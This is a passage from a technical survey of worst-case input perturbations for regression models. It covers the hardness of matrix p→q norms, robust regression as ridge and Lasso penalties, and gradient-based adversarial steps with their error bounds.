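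Hopkins and Tiegel (2026), in *Algorithms with Polynomially-Improved Approximation Factors for the 2→q Norm, and Applications*, summarise what is known about its hardness. Approximating the 2→4 norm to within a factor of 1 + 1/nᶜ, for some constant c, is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, the squared loss is therefore not exactly solvable at p = 4/3, although it is at p = 1 and p = 2. No NP-hardness result rules out a constant-factor approximation. However, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which assumes that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time, implies that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves one. Anderson, Bakshi and Hopkins (2026), in *Entrywise Low-Rank Approximation and Matrix p→q Norms via Global Correlation Rounding*, add that such an algorithm would also refute the Small-Set Expansion Hypothesis, an unproved claim that small, nearly isolated groups of vertices in a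 graph are hard to detect.

Upper bounds are easier to obtain. At p = 4/3, the norm is at most the geometric mean of its exact values at p = 1 (the length of the longest column) and p = 2 (the largest singular value). Steinberg used this kind of interpolation, which is accurate to within a factor of d^(1/8), or about 2.30 for an MNIST image. Guth and colleagues improved the factor to 2^(1/3)d^(1/12), or about 2.20, by also testing the direction of every column in the output space.

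Hopkins and Tiegel changed this cell of the table in May 2026. Their factor for p = 4/3 is m^(1/8), which depends on the outputs instead of the inputs. With ten outputs it is 1.33 for the length and 1.78 for the squared loss, whatever the number of pixels. (They state it in terms of the columns of the transposed matrix, which are the outputs here.)

For a direction u in the output space, let

M(u) = Σⱼ (Θⱼᵀu)² ΘⱼΘⱼᵀ

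The fourth power of the norm equals the largest eigenvalue of M(u) over all unit vectors u, but maximising that eigenvalue directly is hard. Hopkins and Tiegel replace it with the Frobenius norm (the root of the sum of the squared entries), which for an m × m matrix of this kind is at most √m times as large. A factor of √m in the fourth power becomes a factor of m^(1/8) in the norm. They then bound the Frobenius norm by ordinary eigenvalue computations. The algorithm looks for a perturbation by trying the coordinate axes of the output space, the columns of Θ and the leading eigenvectors from those computations. For an MNIST model with ten outputs, this takes on the order of 10⁸ operations.

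Anderson and colleagues obtained a different kind of guarantee for pairs with p < 2 < q. When p = 4/3, the residual is zero and the loss is a sum of fourth powers, they find the maximum loss to within η times the sum of the largest losses that each output could reach separately. This guarantee is informative when a single perturbation can bring most outputs close to their separate maxima. But the exponent of the running time is of order η⁻¹⁶, and η⁻¹⁶ is 65,536 for η = 1/2, so the result is purely theoretical.

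*An Argmax Principle for Sum-of-Squares Relaxations on the Sphere* (2026) proves that, for even exponents 2 ≤ p < q, stronger semidefinite relaxations reach any desired relative accuracy once their degree is large enough. This result does not change the fifth row of the table. If a fixed degree were enough for p above 2, that would contradict the hardness result.

### Absolute errors under the maximum norm

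If the loss is the sum of the absolute errors and each feature has its own limit, the zero-residual problem is to compute the ∞→1 norm. The semidefinite relaxation can overestimate this norm by a factor of up to the Grothendieck constant, whose exact value is unknown. Guth and colleagues give π/2 ≈ 1.571 as the factor for the whole region p ≥ 2 ≥ q. That is too low here, because the constant is at least 1.6769.

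Several papers narrowed the known range for the Grothendieck constant in 2026. *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than π/(2log(1+√2))−10^{-5}* (2026) lowered the 1977 upper bound of about 1.782 by 10⁻⁵. *The Grothendieck Constant is Strictly Larger than Davie-Reeds' Bound* (2026) raised the lower bound for the first time since the 1980s, though the first two such improvements that year were only 10⁻²⁶ and 10⁻¹², according to *Long-Horizon AI Research for Grothendieck Constant* (2026). *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant* (2026) continues the work on both bounds.

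Approximating this norm within any factor below π/2 is proven to be NP-hard. If the Unique Games Conjecture is true, that threshold rises to the Grothendieck constant. OpenAI published a claimed proof of the conjecture in October 2026. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, records a formal version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, but did not compile it. Xie also notes that none of the released manuscripts had been peer reviewed. *Graph Partitioning with Demands* (2026) does not treat the conjecture as proved, because the Lean verification contains an admitted gap.

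### Estimators for practical use

The second form of the problem suggests a simple heuristic. It starts with any perturbation δ, finds the u for which uᵀ(r + Θδ) equals the length of the error, and replaces δ with the worst perturbation for the one-output model with weights Θᵀu. It repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. No step can reduce the loss. When the residual is zero, this is the power method that David Boyd proposed in 1974.

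The method can stop at a local maximum, such as δ = (1, 1). There the error is (0, 3), so u = (0, 1) and Θᵀu = (1, 1), which gives the same δ again. Nicholas Higham later added a carefully chosen starting point. According to Guth and colleagues, his guarantee for the 4→4 norm is m^(1/4), compared with m^(1/8) for Steinberg's method, which requires solving a semidefinite program.

If no weight is negative and p ≥ q, the power method finds the global maximum for zero residual. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan proved that it comes within any chosen relative error in polynomial time. After changing the weights slightly so that all are positive, they show that the method has only one positive fixed point. At each step, the smallest and largest ratios between the entries of the new and old vectors give lower and upper bounds on the norm, so a program can stop when the bounds are close enough. *Approximating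 q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (2025) speeds up the computation by first replacing the matrix with a smaller one made of rescaled rows. *A Fast and Accurate Algorithm for the p→q Norm* (2026) gives a method for sparse matrices with a running time that grows only logarithmically with the required precision.

Non-negative weights do not help in the same way when p < q. Let Θ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, with p = 4/3, q = 2 and ε = 1. Changing either input alone gives an error of length 1. But if the power method starts from a perturbation with two equal entries, it stays there, with an error of length 0.84.

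For general matrices, the estimator of Guth and colleagues needs only matrix products and a singular vector. Its worst-case factor for a million-by-million matrix is 3.985 for the 2→4 norm and 11.081 for any p→q norm. The bound for a particular matrix is often tighter. They tested the 2→4 norm on matrices that record which vertices are joined in 13 graphs from applications, with up to 540,486 vertices. The guaranteed factors were between 1.33 and 2.60, and between 1.84 and 3.51 after rescaling by the number of edges at each vertex. When they tested every row instead of only the longest, they found a better vector in 8 of the 26 cases and improved the guarantee in more than 80%.

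## One perturbation that reaches many data points

If the model has one output and each example's perturbation has its own limit, we can find the worst case separately for each example and add up the losses. This fails when a single limit covers the whole dataset or when the same error affects several examples.

Put the n training inputs into the rows of a data matrix X, so that r = Xw − t is now the vector of all n residuals. The adversary adds a matrix Δ to X, and the residuals become r + Δw. Row i of Δ is the perturbation of example i. If one limit applies to Δ as a whole, the adversary can spend most of it on a few examples. For a limit on the Frobenius norm, the largest possible error has a familiar form:

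max over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ε of ‖r + Δw‖₂ = ‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₂

This is the one-output formula with the length of the residual vector in place of |r|.

### The worst perturbation has rank one

Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, prove a general version. Let g be the norm that measures the residual vector, and let h be any norm on the weights. The induced norm of Δ is the largest value of g(Δβ)/h(β) over all non-zero vectors β. If this norm must not exceed ε, then

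max over Δ of g(r + Δw) = g(r) + εh(w)

The error is at most g(r) + εh(w), because g(r + Δw) ≤ g(r) + g(Δw) by the triangle inequality and g(Δw) ≤ εh(w) by the definition of the induced norm.

To reach this value, the adversary needs a Δ that lengthens the residual vector without turning it. Choose v such that vᵀw = h(w) and |vᵀβ| ≤ h(β) for every β, which is possible by the definition of the dual norm. Then take

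Δ = (ε/g(r)) r vᵀ

This gives Δw = εh(w) r/g(r), a nonnegative multiple of r with norm εh(w), so g(r + Δw) = g(r) + εh(w). Δ also stays within the limit, because g(Δβ) = ε|vᵀβ| ≤ εh(β) for every β. If all the residuals are zero, any vector u with g(u) = 1 can replace r/g(r).

This Δ has rank one because every row is a multiple of v. The multiple for row i is proportional to rᵢ, so the examples with the largest residuals move furthest. For w = (3, 4), r = (0.6, 0.8) and a Frobenius limit of 0.1, the worst perturbation is Δ = [[0.036, 0.048], [0.048, 0.064]], which raises the residuals to 0.9 and 1.2 and the length of r from 1 to 1.5. If each example had its own Euclidean limit of 0.1, both residuals would grow by 0.5, to 1.1 and 1.3, and the length would be about 1.70.

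When g and h are both Euclidean, the induced norm is the largest singular value of Δ, which is usually smaller than the Frobenius norm. But the two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix, because it has only one non-zero singular value. The adversary therefore gains nothing when the limit is on the induced norm instead of the Frobenius norm, and the formula holds for any p-norm of the singular values.

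The inner maximisation is still non-convex, but it is easy to solve because the possible changes Δw fill the ball g(u) ≤ εh(w), and the same norm g measures the loss. The farthest point of this ball therefore always lies in the direction of r. With several outputs and a Euclidean limit, Θδ instead fills an ellipse, and the farthest point usually lies in another direction.

### Ridge regression and the Lasso

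In *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997) minimised the worst-case length of the residual vector when the data are unknown but bounded. Their method uses second-order cone programming, a form of convex optimisation with constraints on Euclidean lengths, and takes about as long as one singular value decomposition of the data matrix. They interpret it as Tikhonov regularisation (ridge regression), which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₂² to the squared loss.

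The connection follows from setting the gradient of ‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₂ to zero. If neither r nor w is zero at the minimum, the best weights satisfy

(XᵀX + αI)w = Xᵀt, with α = ε‖r‖₂/‖w‖₂

These are the equations of ridge regression with parameter α. The limit ε determines the penalty strength α, but α also depends on the weights, so a program has to find it by solving an equation in one unknown. Sayed and co-authors (1997) treated a similar problem, including the case where only selected columns of the data matrix are uncertain. If the Frobenius norm of the perturbation to those columns is limited, the penalty contains only their weights.

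In Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, the adversary has a separate limit for each feature. Column j of Δ contains the changes to feature j in all the examples, and its Euclidean length is at most cⱼ. This suits data in which each feature comes from a noisy processing step of known accuracy. The worst case is

‖r‖₂ + Σ cⱼ|wⱼ|

The proof again uses the triangle inequality. Since Δw is the sum of the columns of Δ, each multiplied by its weight, it is longest when every column has the maximum allowed length and all the products point the same way. The adversary points a column along r if its weight is positive and against r if its weight is negative. In the example with w = (3, 4), an adversary limited to columns of length 0.1 can raise the length of the residual vector from 1 to 1.7.

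With equal limits, the penalty is a multiple of ‖w‖₁, as in the Lasso, a regression method that usually sets many weights to exactly zero. Xu and colleagues explain these zeros by arguing that a feature receives a non-zero weight only if it remains relevant under every allowed perturbation. More precisely, the optimality conditions allow a weight to be zero if |xⱼᵀr|/‖r‖₂ ≤ cⱼ, where xⱼ is column j of X and r is the residual vector. The left side is the length of the smallest change to xⱼ that makes it perpendicular to r. The best weights therefore leave out a feature if the adversary could remove all its correlation with the residuals.

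Xu and colleagues also let the limits on different columns depend on each other. If the adversary must keep some norm of the list of column lengths below ε, and that norm does not depend on the signs or order of the entries, the penalty is ε times the dual norm of w. The Euclidean norm gives El Ghaoui and Lebret's Frobenius limit, and the maximum norm gives the Lasso. If the adversary adds two matrices, one with limited columns and one with a limited Frobenius norm, both penalties appear, as in the elastic net, which combines ridge regression and the Lasso.

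As Bertsimas and Ma (2024) point out in *Robust Regression over Averaged Uncertainty*, these results concern the length of the residual vector, whereas ridge regression and the Lasso normally use its square. Squaring the length changes the penalty coefficient but not the family of solutions. If some weights minimise ‖r‖₂ + ρh(w) and leave a non-zero error of length R, they also minimise ‖r‖₂² + 2ρR h(w), because the slope of the squared length is 2R times the slope of the length. The coefficient that corresponds to a given limit therefore depends on the data through R. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) restates the theorem of Xu and colleagues as an equivalence with the standard Lasso, subject to this change of coefficient.

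Averaging over perturbations gives the usual squared penalty. If the set contains −Δ whenever it contains Δ, the term linear in Δ cancels, and the average of ‖r + Δw‖₂² over the set is ‖r‖₂² + wᵀPw, where P is the average of ΔᵀΔ. For sets that treat all entries alike, such as a Frobenius ball, P is a multiple of the identity and the result is ridge regression. Bertsimas and Ma propose this average as a less conservative alternative to the worst case, and report better predictions on new data in their experiments.

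### When the formula is only an upper bound

The formula is exact when the limit and the loss measure residual changes in the same way. Bertsimas and Copenhaver also determine what happens when they do not. Let the loss be the q-norm of the residual vector, and let D be the largest q-norm of any vector with n entries and p-norm one. D equals n^(1/q − 1/p) if q ≤ p, and 1 otherwise. The worst-case loss is then at most ‖r‖_q plus the penalty below:

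| Limit of ε on | Penalty | Exact for every residual vector if |
|---|---|---|
| p-norm of all entries of Δ together | εD‖w‖ₚ\* | q = 1, p or ∞ |
| any norm of the singular values in the p-norm family | εD‖w‖₂, with D taken at p = 2 | q = 1, 2 or ∞ |
| p-norm of each column | εD‖w‖₁ | q = 1, p or ∞ |
| p-norm of each row | εn^(1/q)‖w‖ₚ\* | q = 1 or ∞ |

In all other cases with at least two examples and non-zero weights, the bound is too high for almost every residual vector. For q strictly between 1 and ∞, the norm of r + Δw equals the sum of their norms only if Δw points in the same direction as r. But the choices of Δw with the largest q-norm point in only a few directions, and r rarely points in one of them. For q = 1, Δw only has to match the signs of r, and for q = ∞, the adversary only has to increase the largest residual.

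Take the Euclidean loss and a limit of ε on every entry of Δ. Each residual can then change by up to ε‖w‖₁ independently of the others, so the exact worst case is

√(Σ (|rᵢ| + ε‖w‖₁)²)

Bertsimas and Copenhaver bound the worst-case residual norm below by ‖r‖₂ + ε‖w‖₁ and above by ‖r‖₂ + ε√n‖w‖₁. With four examples, r = (3, 0, 0, 0) and ε‖w‖₁ = 1, the exact value is √19 ≈ 4.36 and the bounds are 4 and 5. Reaching the upper bound would require all four residuals to change by the same amount and also in proportion to r, which is impossible here because three entries of r are zero. The gap between the bounds can become large as the number of examples grows.

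This is the per-example problem, which has an exact formula. When Bertsimas and Copenhaver say that robustification and regularisation are not equivalent, they mean that the worst case cannot be written as the original loss plus a penalty on the weights alone. It can still be computed with the formula. The textbook section *Robust approximation* gives a similar formula when each row can vary within its own ellipsoid, and minimises the result by second-order cone programming.

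### The same perturbation for every example

A scale that reads two kilograms too high affects every weighing in the same way. To model such an error, let the adversary choose a single δ and add it to every input. All the residuals then move by the same number s = wᵀδ, and the total loss is Σrᵢ² + 2sΣrᵢ + ns². As with a single example, s ranges from −ε‖w‖* to ε‖w‖* and the worst shift is at one end, now the end with the same sign as the sum of the residuals. The worst-case loss is therefore

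Σrᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖*|Σrᵢ| + nε²‖w‖*²

If the residuals are 1 and −1 and the largest shift is 0.5, the worst shared perturbation gives a total squared error of 2.5. With a separate perturbation for each example, the adversary could reach 4.5. The shared total is lower because a shift that increases one error reduces the other.

Many regression models include an intercept, a constant that shifts every prediction. For fixed weights, the best intercept makes the residuals sum to zero, since this minimises the first term and removes the second. The adversary then adds exactly nε²‖w‖*² to the ordinary squared loss. When the perturbation's Euclidean norm is limited, the result is ridge regression with parameter nε², without the data-dependent coefficient of the Frobenius case.

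The argument also covers errors that affect the examples by different but known amounts. If example i receives aᵢδ, the residuals become r + sa, and the worst-case loss is

‖r‖₂² + 2ε‖w‖*|aᵀr| + ε²‖w‖*²‖a‖₂²

When aᵢ is zero, the error does not affect example i. If several instruments each recorded a different group of examples, and each instrument has its own error and limit, the adversary can choose the worst error for each group separately. The total worst-case loss is then the sum of the groups' worst-case losses.

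### One reading in several rows

Time series models often predict from the current reading and earlier ones (lagged inputs). The same reading then appears in several rows of the data matrix, so an error in it affects several residuals, possibly in opposite directions.

Suppose a model gives weight 1 to the current reading and −1 to the previous one. Three readings z₁, z₂ and z₃ produce two examples, with predictions z₂ − z₁ and z₃ − z₂. If δ contains the changes to the three readings, the residuals change by Aδ, where

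A = [[−1, 1, 0], [0, −1, 1]]

We call A the perturbation-to-residual matrix. Suppose both residuals start at 1 and each reading can change by at most 1. Raising z₂ increases the first residual and lowers the second by the same amount. One worst perturbation is δ = (−1, 1, 1), which gives residuals of 3 and 1 and a loss of 10. Treating the rows separately would let both residuals reach 3, for a loss of 18, but z₂ would have to be raised in the first row and lowered in the second.

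The loss ‖r + Aδ‖² has the same form as the loss of a model with several outputs. A takes the place of Θ, and the examples take the place of the outputs. The earlier methods therefore apply without change:

| Limit on the three readings | Method | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| total change at most 1 | formula that compares the columns of A | 5 |
| Euclidean length at most 1 | trust-region method | 6 |
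| each reading by at most 1 | search over the corners | 10 |

The Euclidean case is degenerate here because r = (1, 1) has no component along (1, −1), the output direction that A stretches most. As a result, the perturbations (−0.789, 0.577, 0.211) and (−0.211, −0.577, 0.789) are equally bad.

For the shared perturbation, every row of A is wᵀ, so A has rank one and the worst case has a formula. If A can have a higher rank, one-output regression is as hard as the several-output problem, because any matrix Θ can occur as A. Suppose the model has a single feature with weight 1, and this feature's value in row i is a linear combination of the readings, with the entries of row i of Θ as coefficients. Changing the readings by δ then changes the residuals by Θδ.

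The problem can be easy even when A has high rank. If the adversary can change every entry of X, subject to a single limit on the Frobenius norm of the change, A has rank n, but all its non-zero singular values equal ‖w‖₂. A therefore stretches every output direction by the same factor, so the adversary's best change to the output again lies along r.

With a separate limit on each reading, the problem is NP-hard even for models with one output and two features. For example, suppose a network of pipes has a pressure gauge at each junction, and a model predicts the flow in each pipe from the pressures at its two ends, with weights 1 and −1. Each pipe is one example, and each gauge reading appears in the rows of all the pipes that meet at its junction, so A is the incidence matrix of the network. If the model fits the data perfectly and each reading can change by up to 1, the worst-case loss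 is four times the network's maximum cut.

The lagged example is much easier because its graph is a path, with each reading connected only to the ones before and after it. The adversary can go through the readings in order. If δ₂ = 1, the first row contributes at most 9 and the second at most 1. If δ₂ = −1, the first contributes at most 1 and the second at most 9, so the largest total is 10 either way. If the model uses L previous readings, a program only has to store the largest loss so far for each of the 2ᴸ sign patterns of the last L changes. The running time doubles with each additional lag but grows only linearly with the length of the series. This dynamic programming method is exact even when A has as many independent rows as there are examples, a case where the corner search for low-rank matrices would be impractical.

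### Exact solutions and bounds for structured data

El Ghaoui and Lebret solve the problem exactly by second-order cone programming when the perturbation has no known structure. If it has a known linear structure, such as that of a Toeplitz matrix (one with equal entries along each diagonal, as in lagged data), they solve the problem in polynomial time by semidefinite programming. When the data are rational functions of the perturbation, they only minimise upper bounds on the worst case. This happens, for example, when a feature is price per square metre and the measured area may be wrong.

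*Robust approximation* shows how the semidefinite program works for a Euclidean limit on δ. It uses the dual problem, which has no gap here. For fixed weights, the worst-case loss is the smallest value of τ + λε² for which the matrix

[[I, A, r], [Aᵀ, λI, 0], [rᵀ, 0, τ]]

is positive semidefinite. This is the S-lemma's condition, in matrix form, for τ + λε² to bound the loss over the whole ball. In the lagged example with a Euclidean limit of 1, the smallest value is reached at λ = τ = 3, which gives 6.

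The entries of A and r depend linearly on the weights, so the same program can also choose the weights. *Robust approximation* gives an example with 50 examples, 20 weights and two uncertain parameters in the unit disc. Over 100,000 random perturbations, the length of the residual vector ranged from about 0.52 to 4.9 for the ordinary least-squares solution, but only from 2.0 to 2.6 for the robust solution. The robust weights were less accurate under favourable perturbations but avoided the largest errors.

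When each reading has its own limit, no polynomial-time method can work for every linear structure unless P = NP, because the pipe network is one of these structures. But if the loss counts only the largest error, treating the rows separately gives the exact worst case, and a linear program can find the best weights. For the squared loss, the worst case is still a convex function of the weights, since it is a maximum of convex functions. Training must therefore minimise a convex function whose value may be NP-hard to compute.

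*Extending the Scope of Robust Quadratic Optimization* (Marandi, Ben-Tal and colleagues, 2019) gives upper and lower bounds on the optimal worst-case loss for some of these harder cases. The method replaces the part of the loss that is quadratic in the perturbation with upper and lower bounds that are linear in the perturbation. It handles a much wider range of limits on the perturbation than earlier approximations, which covered only box or Euclidean limits and mostly gave a bound on one side. The paper tests the method on regression with a limit on the total perturbation.

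## Approximations used in place of the exact maximum

With many outputs and a separate limit on each feature, no fast algorithm finds the worst perturbation exactly unless P = NP. In a neural network, the loss need not even be convex in the perturbation. Adversarial training therefore usually relies on approximations. The simplest replaces the loss with its tangent at the unperturbed input:

‖r + Θδ‖² ≈ ‖r‖² + 2(Θᵀr)ᵀδ

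The first-order approximation drops ‖Θδ‖², the term that makes the exact problem hard. The rest is linear in δ, so its maximum over a norm ball of radius ε is ‖r‖² + 2ε‖Θᵀr‖* for any number of outputs.

### The first-order step

Lyu and colleagues derive the perturbation that attains this maximum for any differentiable loss. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which is 2Θᵀr in regression. For p strictly between 1 and ∞, the method of Lagrange multipliers requires g to be parallel to the gradient of the p-norm at δ. So |gᵢ| is proportional to |δᵢ|^(p−1), and gᵢ and δᵢ have the same sign. Solving for δ and scaling it to norm ε gives

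δᵢ = ε sign(gᵢ)(|gᵢ|/‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), with 1/p + 1/q = 1

This is the one-output rule with g in place of w, so for p = 2 the step points along the gradient. As p grows, the exponent tends to zero and the step becomes ε sign(g). This is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had already proposed. (The formula that Lyu and colleagues print for p = 1 leaves out the absolute value and the sign, so it never lowers a feature.)

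With one output, the gradient is 2rw. The step depends only on the gradient's direction, so it is ε sign(r)v. As long as r is not zero, this is the exact worst perturbation for every norm, so the 2015 approximation solves the one-output case of the problem that Lyu and colleagues called hard. The tangent does underestimate the resulting loss, by ε²‖w‖*².

With several outputs, the step can miss the maximum. Take Θ = diag(2, 1), r = (0.4, 1) and a 1-norm limit of 1. The gradient is (1.6, 2), so the step changes the second input and reaches a loss of 4.16, while changing the first input would give 6.76. The exact formula for the 1-norm takes about as little computation as the step, so there is no reason to approximate here. Under the maximum norm, where the exact problem is hard, the sign step can land on a local maximum that is not the global one, as it does in the earlier two-feature example.

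### Error bounds under a Euclidean limit

For p = 2, the eigenvalues of ΘᵀΘ bound the error. The dropped term ‖Θδ‖² is at most ε²λmax for any allowed perturbation, and at least ε²λmin for any perturbation of length ε, including the first-order step. The largest increase in the loss therefore satisfies

2ε‖Θᵀr‖₂ + ε²λmin ≤ largest increase ≤ 2ε‖Θᵀr‖₂ + ε²λmax

Zhang and colleagues prove the version averaged over random data and point out that the two bounds differ only in higher-order terms in ε.

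If the model has more inputs than outputs, λmin is zero and the lower bound equals the tangent's prediction. The smallest non-zero eigenvalue can replace λmin, because Θᵀr is a combination of the rows of Θ and every such vector is stretched by at least Θ's smallest non-zero singular value. Both bounds are then exact when the model has one output.

The triangle inequality gives another upper bound, (‖r‖ + εs₁)², where s₁ is the largest singular value. It is never better than the eigenvalue bound, because ‖Θᵀr‖ is at most s₁‖r‖. For Θ = diag(2, 1) and r = (1, 1), the values are:

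| Limit ε | Tangent's prediction | Loss after the first-order step | Exact worst-case loss | Eigenvalue upper bound | Triangle upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.447 | 2.481 | 2.482 | 2.487 | 2.606 |
| 1 | 6.47 | 9.87 | 10.20 | 10.47 | 11.66 |
| 10 | 46.7 | 386.7 | 442.3 | 446.7 | 458.6 |

The loss after the step is much closer to the exact maximum than the loss the tangent predicts. For ε = 1, the tangent predicts a loss of 6.47, but the actual loss after the step is 9.87, only 3% below the exact maximum. For small ε, the prediction's error is of order ε², whereas the step's shortfall is of order ε³, because turning a perturbation slightly away from the gradient reduces the linear term very little. For large ε, ‖Θδ‖² dominates, and in this example the ratio of the loss after the step to the exact maximum falls towards 85%.

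Using the tangent to the unsquared length that Lyu and colleagues use gives the same step but a better prediction. For ε = 1, it predicts an error of 2.995, or a squared loss of 8.97. A second-order expansion of the squared loss would not simplify the problem, because the loss is quadratic and therefore equals its own expansion.

### Zero residuals

When the residual r is zero, the gradient 2Θᵀr is also zero, so the formula for the step divides zero by zero. For the sign method, Lyu and colleagues define sign(0) as 0, which makes the step zero. Either way, the tangent predicts no increase in the loss, but the largest possible increase is ε²s₁², which is 4 for Θ = diag(2, 1) and ε = 1. The same happens when r is nonzero but perpendicular to every column of Θ.

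The gradient step does not do much better when the residual is very small. For r = (0, 0.01), the gradient points along the second input, and the step raises the loss to about 1.02. The worst-case loss is about 4.00, which the adversary reaches by changing the first input and barely changing the second. The gradient's direction depends only on the residual, even when the residual contributes almost nothing to the worst-case loss.

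A model that fits its training data perfectly has zero residuals on that data, so it appears completely robust under the first-order approximation, whatever its weights. Classifiers usually avoid this problem. Softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, never assigns the correct class a probability of exactly 1, so the difference between prediction and target is never zero.

With one output, a small random start fixes the gradient step when the residual is zero. The gradient at the starting perturbation δ₀ is then 2(wᵀδ₀)w, which points along w or against it, and both directions are optimal. With several outputs, one step from a random start usually gives only a rough answer, and further steps improve it.

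### The experiments of 2015

Lyu and colleagues tested image classifiers, not regression models. In training, they replaced each image with its perturbed version, which roughly doubled the training time. They tested mainly the Euclidean step, on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Most of their networks were Maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. They trained these with dropout, which switches off random units. The table gives the percentage of unperturbed test images that the networks misclassified.

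| Data and network | No perturbation in training | Sign step (p = ∞) | Euclidean step (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Maxout | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| MNIST, convolutional Maxout | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional Maxout, 40,000 training images | 14.05 | not tested | 13.26 |
| CIFAR-10, the same network, 50,000 training images | 12.93 | not tested | 12.28 |

The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so the two steps differ by two images on the convolutional network. The 0.84% comes from Goodfellow and co-authors, who by then had lowered it to 0.78% with a different architecture and stopping rule. The results suggest that training on perturbed images improved ordinary accuracy, but not that the Euclidean step was clearly better than the sign step.

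Lyu and colleagues measured robustness with Gaussian noise instead of worst-case perturbations. At a standard deviation of 0.3 per pixel, the Euclidean step reduced the Maxout network's error on MNIST from 2.42% to 1.29% and the convolutional network's from 20.17% to 14.36%. On CIFAR-10, error fell only from 16.88% to 16.80%.

Random noise is a much weaker test than an adversary. Noise of this size on an MNIST image has a typical length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. It shifts the prediction of a linear model with weights w by about 0.3‖w‖₂, whereas an adversary limited to a perturbation of the same length can shift it by 8.4‖w‖₂. The experiments do not show how the trained networks would have performed against such an adversary.

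Later methods repeated the step. *Adversarial Robustness with Semi-Infinite Constrained Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2021) describes projected gradient ascent with small sign steps as the most effective strategy in practice. Researchers also added random starting points and multiple restarts, because the method is not guaranteed to find the worst input perturbation for a neural network.

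Robey and colleagues replace the search for a single maximum with sampling. They show that robust training is equivalent to training against a suitable probability distribution over perturbations, which gives more weight to perturbations with a high loss. Their algorithm samples from such a distribution by adding random noise to the gradient steps. Projected gradient ascent is the special case without noise.

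### Projected gradient ascent on a quadratic

For linear regression with a Euclidean limit, repeating the step comes with a guarantee. The update is

δ ← P(δ + ηΘᵀ(r + Θδ))

where η is the step size and P shortens any vector longer than ε to length ε. If η is very large, each update amounts to replacing δ with a vector of length ε along the current gradient. Starting from zero in the example with r = (1, 1) and ε = 1, the first such update is the first-order step, with a loss of 9.87. The next two reach 10.185 and 10.199, and the exact maximum is also 10.199 to three decimals.

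Carmon and Duchi (2020), in *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization*, prove that gradient ascent started at zero converges to the global maximum if the gradient there has a nonzero component along v₁, the most-stretched input direction. In regression, this condition is that c₁, the component of the residual along u₁, is not zero. Their theorem covers general quadratics and limits the step size, but the regression loss is convex in δ, so their argument works here for any positive step size.

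In the proof, the component of the perturbation along vᵢ, written zᵢ, starts at zero. Each update adds ηsᵢ(cᵢ + sᵢzᵢ) to zᵢ and then may shrink the result, so zᵢ never takes the opposite sign to cᵢ. Any point where the method can stop satisfies (λ − s₁²)z₁ = s₁c₁ for some λ ≥ 0. If c₁ is not zero, z₁ cannot be zero either, so it has the same sign as c₁ and λ must exceed s₁². As shown for the Euclidean case, this condition identifies the global maximum.

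The example r = (0, 1) violates the assumption because the first output has no residual. At the unperturbed input, the gradient points along the second input. Since z₁ = 0, each update leaves it at zero. The method ends at δ = (0, 1) with a loss of 4, although the worst-case loss is 16/3 ≈ 5.33.

This point is not a local maximum, because moving to (0.1, 0.995) raises the loss to about 4.02. Near (0, 1), each update with a very large η doubles the ratio of the first component to the second, so a run that starts with a first component of 0.001 moves away from (0, 1) in about ten updates and then converges to one of the two worst perturbations, (±0.943, 0.333). With a limit of at most 1/3, starting at zero would have led to the worst perturbation, which then lies entirely along the second input.

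In *Globally Solving the Trust Region Subproblem Using Simple First-Order Methods*, Beck and Vaisbourd run the method once from zero and once from a random point and keep the better result, which is a global maximum with probability one. The start at zero works when the residual has a component along the most-stretched output directions, and the random start works when it has none. Their guarantee also applies to the conditional gradient method, which for the regression loss is the same as the update with a very large η.

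A random start alone can miss the worst case. With r = (1, 1) again and a limit of 3, updates with a very large η starting from (−3, 0) converge to about (−2.97, 0.43), where the loss is 26.4. Starting from zero leads to the worst case, where the loss is about 50.3. According to Carmon and Duchi, when the eigenvalues of the quadratic are all different, there is at most one local optimum besides the global one.

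*Hölderian error bounds and Kurdyka-Łojasiewicz inequality for the trust region subproblem* (2019) shows that, close to the solution, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step, except in an ill-conditioned case where it falls in proportion to 1/k² after k steps. For r = (0, 1), that slow case occurs at ε = 1/3, the threshold at which the adversary starts using the first input. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (2022) reformulates the problem so that projected gradient steps almost always reach the global optimum.

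Each step only multiplies vectors by Θ and Θᵀ, which helps when the matrix is too large to decompose. Krylov methods get more from the same products. With at most t products with ΘᵀΘ, they find the best perturbation among all linear combinations of Θᵀr, ΘᵀΘΘᵀr and so on, including every point that gradient ascent from zero could reach in t steps. Outside the degenerate case, a model with ten outputs needs at most ten such vectors for an exact answer, apart from rounding errors. But for r = (0, 1), all the vectors lie along the second input, so a Krylov method cannot leave that direction either. Carmon and Duchi solve this by slightly changing the linear term at random or by adding a random direction to the set.

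These guarantees do not extend to a box. In the false-peak example, ascent from zero raises both features together and stops at the wrong corner.

### A penalty in place of the limit

The penalty from the dual problem can also replace the limit altogether, with the same multiplier γ for every example:

max over δ of ‖r + Θδ‖² − γ‖δ‖²

If γ is larger than s₁², the penalty curves downwards more strongly than the loss curves upwards in every direction. The objective is then strictly concave, with a single maximum and no false peaks. Setting its gradient to zero gives δ = (γI − ΘᵀΘ)⁻¹Θᵀr, and the maximum value is

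γrᵀ(γI − ΘΘᵀ)⁻¹r

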